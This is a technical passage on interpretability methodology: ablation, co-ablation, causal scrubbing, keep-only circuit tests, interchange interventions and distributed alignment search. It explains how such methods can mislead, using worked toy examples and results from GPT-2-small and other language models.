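Researchers can expose both redundancy and self-repair by removing several components together. When Gong and colleagues removed the three Name Movers and eight backups at once, the logit difference fell by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 they got by adding up the eleven separate effects. In MambaVision, knocking out groups of components likewise did several times as much damage as the individual knockouts added together.

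The difficulty is choosing which components to remove together. GPT-2-small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of any size. Testing every pair is feasible on a small model, but it misses cases where three components carry the same information and any one of them is enough.

Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they checked whether their circuit was complete. They wanted the circuit and the full model to respond alike when any set of the circuit's heads was removed. The 26 heads form 67 million sets, so they tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. The random sets and whole classes suggested that the circuit was complete, but the sets built one head at a time gave mismatches of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

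Conditional co-ablation avoids the search by starting from a known group of primary heads. For 141 candidates, it needs 283 runs over the prompts. Testing each candidate with each primary head separately needs 567 and gives a slightly lower AUC of 0.927. Gong and colleagues ran the full scan on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in six minutes on one GPU. But someone has to supply the primary heads, and the method doesn't show which of them a given backup replaces.

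Shapley values need no starting group. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. To calculate a component's Shapley value, a researcher removes all the components one by one, records how much the loss rises when that component is removed, and averages this rise over every possible order of removal. In the two-copy example, removing the first copy doesn't change the loss and removing the second raises it by 0.566 nats, whichever copy goes first, so each copy has a Shapley value of 0.283 nats. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applies the idea to neurons.

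The exact calculation needs the loss for every possible set, so in practice researchers have to sample sets. Averaging also hides how the components interact. Two independent components that each raise the loss by 0.283 nats when removed get the same values as the two copies, even though removing just one of them does harm and removing just one copy does not. Many of the sets also leave out most of the network, so the values partly reflect the behavior of badly damaged models.

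### Cancellation

A critique of causal scrubbing shows how cancellation can let a false hypothesis pass. Its authors built small artificial programs whose workings they knew. One program adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is +1 or −1 at random, but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. Its average absolute error is therefore 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number plays no part, so causal scrubbing replaces it with the last number from a random donor:

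- On half of the inputs the donor's number is the same, and the error stays at 2.
- On a quarter, −1 replaces +1, and the error falls to 0.
- On a quarter, +1 replaces −1, and the error rises to 4.

The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Setting the last number to its mean of zero also leaves the average at 2, with errors of 1 and 3. With squared error, however, scrambling would have raised the average from 4 to 6. According to the critique, cancellation is more likely when a model performs poorly, because the swaps then have more room to improve its answers.

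The critique recommends looking at the loss on each input. In this example, the average absolute change in error is 1, which exposes the problem. Scoring against the intact model's predictions also prevents cancellation.

In reply, one of causal scrubbing's developers regretted having presented it as a test of hypotheses, and now preferred to describe it as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis, which researchers can then compare with the model's behaviour. They also suggested choosing the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst, instead of making all of them. The critics agreed that this worst-case version would probably catch their examples, but warned that it might reveal less about how wrong a hypothesis is.

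Another reply in defense of the average was that researchers sometimes want to explain why a model does well overall, and a measure based on individual outputs would penalize an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise. This is a fair reason to use the average for studying overall performance, but an unchanged average doesn't show that the removed component has no effect.

Individual losses are also noisier. Scrambling gives a different result with each donor, so a researcher needs several donors per input. Taking absolute values then turns any remaining noise into an apparent effect. Almost any disturbance changes individual losses a little, so the average absolute change should be compared with the change from a control disturbance of the same size.

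### Inputs that the test set lacks

Rushing and Nanda found that heads had large direct effects on only a small share of tokens, so for each head they studied self-repair on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most.

The backup heads show how the choice of prompts can mislead. They contribute little on intact indirect-object prompts, which is why Wang and colleagues first took them for a separate kind of head. But Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, some of them copy names without a knockout. A researcher who removed them only on indirect-object prompts could conclude that they do almost nothing.

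Even a small change to the prompts can produce behaviour that was absent from the original test. Wang and colleagues repeated the right name by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives the milk away. GPT-2-small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Some heads that normally attend to the repeated subject now also attended to the second "Mary", which never happens in the original prompts.

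A random sample can miss rare cases. If a component matters on one input in 1,000, a test set of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none of them. A 95% chance of including at least one requires about 3,000 inputs. Searching a large body of text for inputs on which the component's output is unusual takes less compute than running the knockout on all of it, because one ordinary run records every component's output.

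## What it means when a removal does harm

Suppose that removing a component raises the loss far more than a size-matched null does at the same place. A researcher might then make any of four claims about the component:

- Dependence: the model's performance on these inputs depends on it.
- Specificity: this task depends on it more than other tasks do.
- Sufficiency: together with a few other components, it is enough to perform the task.
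- Mechanism: it computes what its label says, such as the position of a name.

Removal tests dependence directly. It can also test specificity if the researcher measures the damage on other tasks. It does not establish sufficiency or mechanism, however large the damage is.

For example, let r and t each be +1 or −1 at random, with one component holding r and another holding t. The right answer is A when r and t are equal and B when they differ. The logit for A is 2rt and the logit for B is 0, so the intact loss is 0.127 nats. Mean knockout of r sets it to 0, which makes the logit for A 0 on every input and raises the loss to 0.693 nats. Mean knockout of z in the two-value example had the same effect, but z determined the right answer. The value of r alone gives no information about the answer, because A is right half the time whatever r is. It would therefore be wrong to label r's component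 "the answer" because the model fails without it.

### Specificity

Some components are needed for every task, so removing them harms performance whatever the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested how often this explains the damage from removing a circuit. They used five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

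They built and tested each circuit in four steps:

1. For each of 1,000 prompts, write an altered prompt with a different answer. Estimate from gradients how much each component's value matters to the difference.
2. Keep the 10% of components with the highest scores on that prompt.
3. Define the task's circuit as the components that make this list on at least half of the prompts.
4. Set the whole circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new prompts from each task.

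The specificity gap for a task is the accuracy lost by removing its own circuit, minus the average accuracy lost on the same task by removing each of the other five circuits. Li and Subramani also compared each circuit with a random set of the same number and types of components. They repeated everything with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which calculate the gradients differently, and with circuits made of single MLP neurons.

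| Circuit made of | Scoring method | Share of intact accuracy lost, beyond the random set | Specificity gap, zero knockout (points) | Specificity gap, mean knockout (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 56% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 11% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 49% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 50% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The first row shows that the models depend on the removed circuit, but not that the circuit is specific to its task. Removing a circuit of heads and MLP blocks did far more damage than removing a random set, but removing another task's circuit did nearly as much. The average RelP gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points, while the other three models had gaps near zero.

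Li and Subramani found the same pattern with mean knockout, where they replaced each component's value with its average over altered prompts from the task under test. This average kept whatever those prompts have in common. The low specificity of the larger components is therefore not a side effect of setting their values to zero.

The circuits' contents explain much of the result. For addition in Llama-3.2-3B, EAP-IG's list for the average prompt included all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. Removing every MLP block would harm any task, and it leaves none for a random control set of the same type. The 56% therefore probably overstates how much these circuits matter compared with a fair control. The six circuits in this model shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the token that opens every text.

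A stricter version of the test avoids some of this overlap. Li and Subramani took only components that appeared on every prompt's list, and separated those shared by two tasks from those used by only one. Removing the shared components usually did the most damage. Removing one task's own components generally harmed other tasks about as much as that task. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its own components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%.

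Neuron circuits were much more specific but described each task less completely. Neurons that recurred on at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's list, compared with 89% for heads and MLP blocks under EAP-IG. Removing the recurring neurons didn't change accuracy on the indirect-object task. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits.

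Specificity also depends on which other tasks are tested. The two sets of science questions use similar neurons, so including both makes each look less specific. If all the tasks had been science questions, even neurons might have shown almost no specificity.

A researcher can apply the same idea within a single prediction by comparing a removal's effect on the predicted token with its effect on all the others. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with GPT-2-small's architecture and removed 64 components at a time. He then divided the fall in the predicted token's logit by the average absolute change in the other logits. This ratio was 5.5 when he chose components for their positive contribution to the predicted token's logit, and 3.2 when he chose them for the absolute size of their contribution, partly because the second ranking includes components that lower that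 logit.

### Keeping only the circuit

A test that replaces everything outside a circuit, like Li and Janson's, is a keep-only test. It measures sufficiency by checking whether the model still gives the same answer.

A component can pass a removal test and fail a keep-only test, or the reverse. In the example with r and t, the model needs both components, but keeping either one alone leaves the logit at 0. In the two-copy example, either copy is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary.

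The replacement value matters more in a keep-only test, because the researcher replaces nearly the whole network. Oskin compared three replacement values on the components his method identified as carrying a prediction.

| Test | Zero | Mean | Scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the circuit: the prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keep only the circuit: the prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

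The removal results differ by at most 7 points, while the keep-only results differ by 30. Oskin attributes this contrast to the many components that push against the predicted token. In his model, their combined push was typically twenty times the net contribution of all components.

Suppose the kept circuit adds 2 to the right answer's lead over its nearest rival, other helpful components add 9, and opposing components subtract 10. The intact model leads by 1. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes both the other helpful components and the opposing ones, so the lead rises to 2. If the opposing components subtract 10 on every input, but the other helpful ones add only 5 on average, mean knockout leaves a lead of 2 + 5 − 10 = −3 and the answer changes. Zeroing can therefore make a circuit look sufficient when the right answer would have lost its lead with the usual opposition present.

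This is a good reason to distrust the 33%, but the 3% may also be wrong. After scrambling, thousands of components write values that suit other inputs, and these can push the model towards other tokens. This effect, called spoofing, can make a useful circuit look worthless. Optimal constants worked much better for Li and Janson's circuits, but Oskin's comparison doesn't include them.

Small samples can mislead too. Oskin compared a circuit extended to include the components that feed it with an equally large set of the highest direct contributors. The extended circuit preserved 54% of 28 predictions and the other set preserved 32%, each with a margin of error of about 19 points. On 150 predictions, the extended circuit preserved 60% and the other set 65%.

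### Searching for a sufficient set

Failing a keep-only test shows only that the particular set tested is insufficient. Oskin therefore searched for sets that could pass. For each prediction, he started with the smallest group of top contributors whose removal changed the answer, typically 13 components. He then set every other component at the position being predicted to zero. If the answer changed, he found a member of the group that had lost its input and added the components that normally supply that input. Once the right token came back, he removed every component the set could do without.

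The model gave the same token with no components kept on 12% of the 150 predictions, so these were excluded. The search succeeded on 115 of the rest, typically with a set of 8 of the 46,080 components. Eight random components never reproduced the prediction, and the eight largest contributors did so only 7% of the time. Knowing which components matter when removed is therefore a poor guide to which ones can do the task alone.

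The search uses the right token as its target and changes the set of components until the model produces it. There are about 5 × 10³² possible sets of eight, so finding one that works is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be. Oskin checked whether the sets produced the same token regardless of context by keeping the same components in other contexts, where the intact model gave a different answer. The original token appeared only 7% of the time, so the output does depend on context.

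The sufficient sets are not unique. When Oskin started from random components instead, the search succeeded almost as often, and in a fifth of the cases where both searches succeeded, the two sets shared no components. Finding a sufficient set therefore doesn't show that the intact model relies on that set rather than another. The result also applies to only one position, because the rest of the text still passes through the intact network.

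### Predicting the result of a swap

A knockout tests only whether the output gets worse. A claim about what a component computes has a more specific implication, that setting the component to a chosen value should change the output in a particular way.

An interchange intervention tests this prediction. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe the method as part of causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simpler program that is supposed to explain it:

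1. Write the hypothesis as a program with named variables, and assign one variable to a part of the network.
2. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
3. Run the program on the base, but give the variable the value it has on the source. The result is the predicted answer.
4. Run the network on the base, but copy in the assigned part's value from the source.
5. Repeat this for many pairs and count how often the network gives the predicted answer. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

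In the example with r and t, suppose the hypothesis is that the first component holds r. Copying the component's value from the source gives the network r from the source and t from the base, as the program predicts, so the accuracy is 100%. If the hypothesis is instead that the component holds the answer, the program predicts the source's answer. The network gives that answer only when t is the same on both inputs, so the accuracy is 50%. A knockout would raise the loss to 0.693 nats under either hypothesis.

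An interchange intervention, unlike causal scrubbing, can also swap values that should change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test when they wrote a different character count into Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the variable when it lies along an unknown direction. DAS leaves the network unchanged and uses gradient descent to adjust a direction so that copying the activation's coordinate along it makes the predicted answer more likely. Because DAS searches for any direction that has this effect, it can find one that the network doesn't normally use.

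### Dormant subspaces

A dormant subspace has almost no effect when a researcher swaps its values between real inputs, but can change the output when set to unusual values. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network with three hidden units to show how such a subspace can mislead. The network turns a number x into the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output equals x.

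The first unit varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 lies halfway between the first two units. The table shows the output for x = 1 after swapping in values from x = 5, and after deleting the same part by projection.

| Part changed | Output after the swap | Output after deletion |
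|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| First unit | 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | 1 | 1 |
| First and second units together | 1 | 1 |
| The direction v | 5 | 0 |
| Third unit | 5 | 0 |

The first unit differs by 4 between the two inputs. A swap along v adds half of that difference to each of the first two units, so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap therefore switches on the dormant second unit because the disconnected first unit varies between the inputs.

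Deleting v is just as misleading. It changes the hidden values to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the second unit then cancels the third. Both tests give the same result for v as for the third unit, although the intact network sends nothing through v to the output. Restoring the mean doesn't help, because the output then equals the average of x on every input. Changing the first two units together reveals the mistake, since that change includes everything along v and has no effect.

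### The illusion in GPT-2-small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect on the indirect-object task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two names comes first, and the Name Mover Heads use this signal to find the right name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little.

They used DAS to find a direction inside this MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names. They copied its value between prompts with the names in swapped positions and measured how far the logit difference fell. A fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name on average. They then repeated the test with only the part of the direction that can affect later layers, and again with the whole component.

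| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its readable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its unreadable part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole component | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP column matches the toy network. Most of the effect disappears without the part that doesn't affect later layers, and swapping the whole MLP slightly helps the model. An MLP in GPT-2-small has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream with 768 coordinates, so at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

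A learned direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without its unreadable part. "Readable" is only an approximation, because it covers only what three Name Mover Heads use to decide where to attend. The 13.9% shows that other components use some of the unreadable part.

They found the same illusion for facts. In GPT-2-XL, swapping activations along a learned direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, although swapping all of that MLP's activations had little effect. They argue that this explains why editing a layer's weights can change a fact even when earlier tests suggest that the layer doesn't store it.

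Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that Wu and colleagues (2024) dispute the interpretation. Makelov and colleagues themselves discuss an alternative, in which the MLP might contain two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel each other. Swapping along only one would then expose a real signal. They think this is unlikely, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

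They also acknowledge that their toy network is inconclusive, because rotating its three hidden coordinates can make v look like the true path and the third unit look like a mixture of disconnected and dormant directions. In GPT-2-small, the same rotation would have to mix the MLP's hidden units with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the network. The case against the MLP direction therefore depends on treating those parts as meaningful units.

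### Values outside the natural range

The swap in the toy network produced the hidden values (3, 2, 1), but the second value is always 0 on real inputs. Grant and colleagues show that such departures from natural activations are common. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius r, one may lie at the far right edge and another at the top. Combining the first's horizontal coordinate with the second's vertical coordinate gives a point √2 r from the centre, outside the disc.

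They also measured how far activations in real networks moved outside their natural range after three kinds of change: shifting them along the average difference between two groups, replacing them with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions, and swapping them along directions found by DAS. In each case, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

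Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. In the two-copy example, later layers use only the sign of z1 + z2, so raising one copy from 1 to 1.5 has no effect if the other is also positive. They call a departure pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't use, or changes behaviour that the experiment doesn't test. Activating such a pathway can make a false hypothesis look correct, as in the MLP.

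Whether a change is harmful also depends on the claim. A change that later layers cancel doesn't affect a claim about the final output, but it can invalidate a claim about the layer where it occurs.

Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS for altered activations that stray from natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the activations then strayed less, and interchange accuracy didn't fall. The penalty isn't a complete safeguard, because values within the normal range can also mislead later components about the input.

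### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the residual stream of GPT-2-small, swapping the direction learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, while swapping the whole stream lowered it by 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that a larger effect like this can come from the way DAS chooses a direction, though researchers often interpret it as a sign that they have isolated the variable more cleanly.

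Let Δ be the change in an activation between the base and the source, and let w be the gradient, which gives the sensitivity of the output to each coordinate. For small changes, the effects are approximately:

- copying the whole activation: w·Δ
- copying only the part along a unit direction d: (w·d)(d·Δ)

The effects along any full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole. So one direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the others is in the opposite direction.

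Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying the whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does copying along (1, 0), the direction in which the activation changed. Copying along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, while copying along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The extra 0.207 comes from shifting the activation along the second coordinate, which the input doesn't change, rather than from a cleaner version of the variable. If w is instead (0, 1), copying the whole activation has no effect, but copying along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which is the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described.

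When all pairs of inputs share one direction w, the largest possible effect, relative to the whole, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between w and the average change. The ratio is 1.2 at 45° and 3.4 at 80°, so a learned direction can seem several times as powerful as the activation that contains it.

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect until the model is almost certain of the predicted answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on tasks from six published sources, in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, copying the whole activation has the same effect as changing the whole input, yet DAS exceeded this effect on almost all tasks. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the DAS effect was 3.0 times as large.

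Training DAS instead to match the effect of changing the whole input removed most of the excess. The network and inputs stayed the same, so the excess came largely from the original training objective. In one exception, on a version of the indirect-object task with twenty names, even the strongest direction found had less effect than changing the whole input.

At most places inside the network, DAS with cross-entropy also had a larger effect than copying the whole activation, including some places where copying it had no significant effect. Interchange accuracy can miss this problem because it measures only whether the answer changed. If copying the whole activation already changes the answer, a direction with three times the effect gets the same score.

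A researcher should report the effect of copying the whole activation alongside the effect of copying along any learned direction. Even a perfect match between the two doesn't identify the variable. For example, if the activation changes by Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the directions of Δ and w both have an effect of 1, although they are 45° apart.

Makelov and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence that their residual-stream direction was genuine. The two name orders gave clearly different values along it. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most affects where the Name Movers attend, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also confirmed that the earlier heads thought to carry the signal write along it. These checks show that the direction varies with the name order and that both earlier and later components use it, which the size of an effect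 can't establish.
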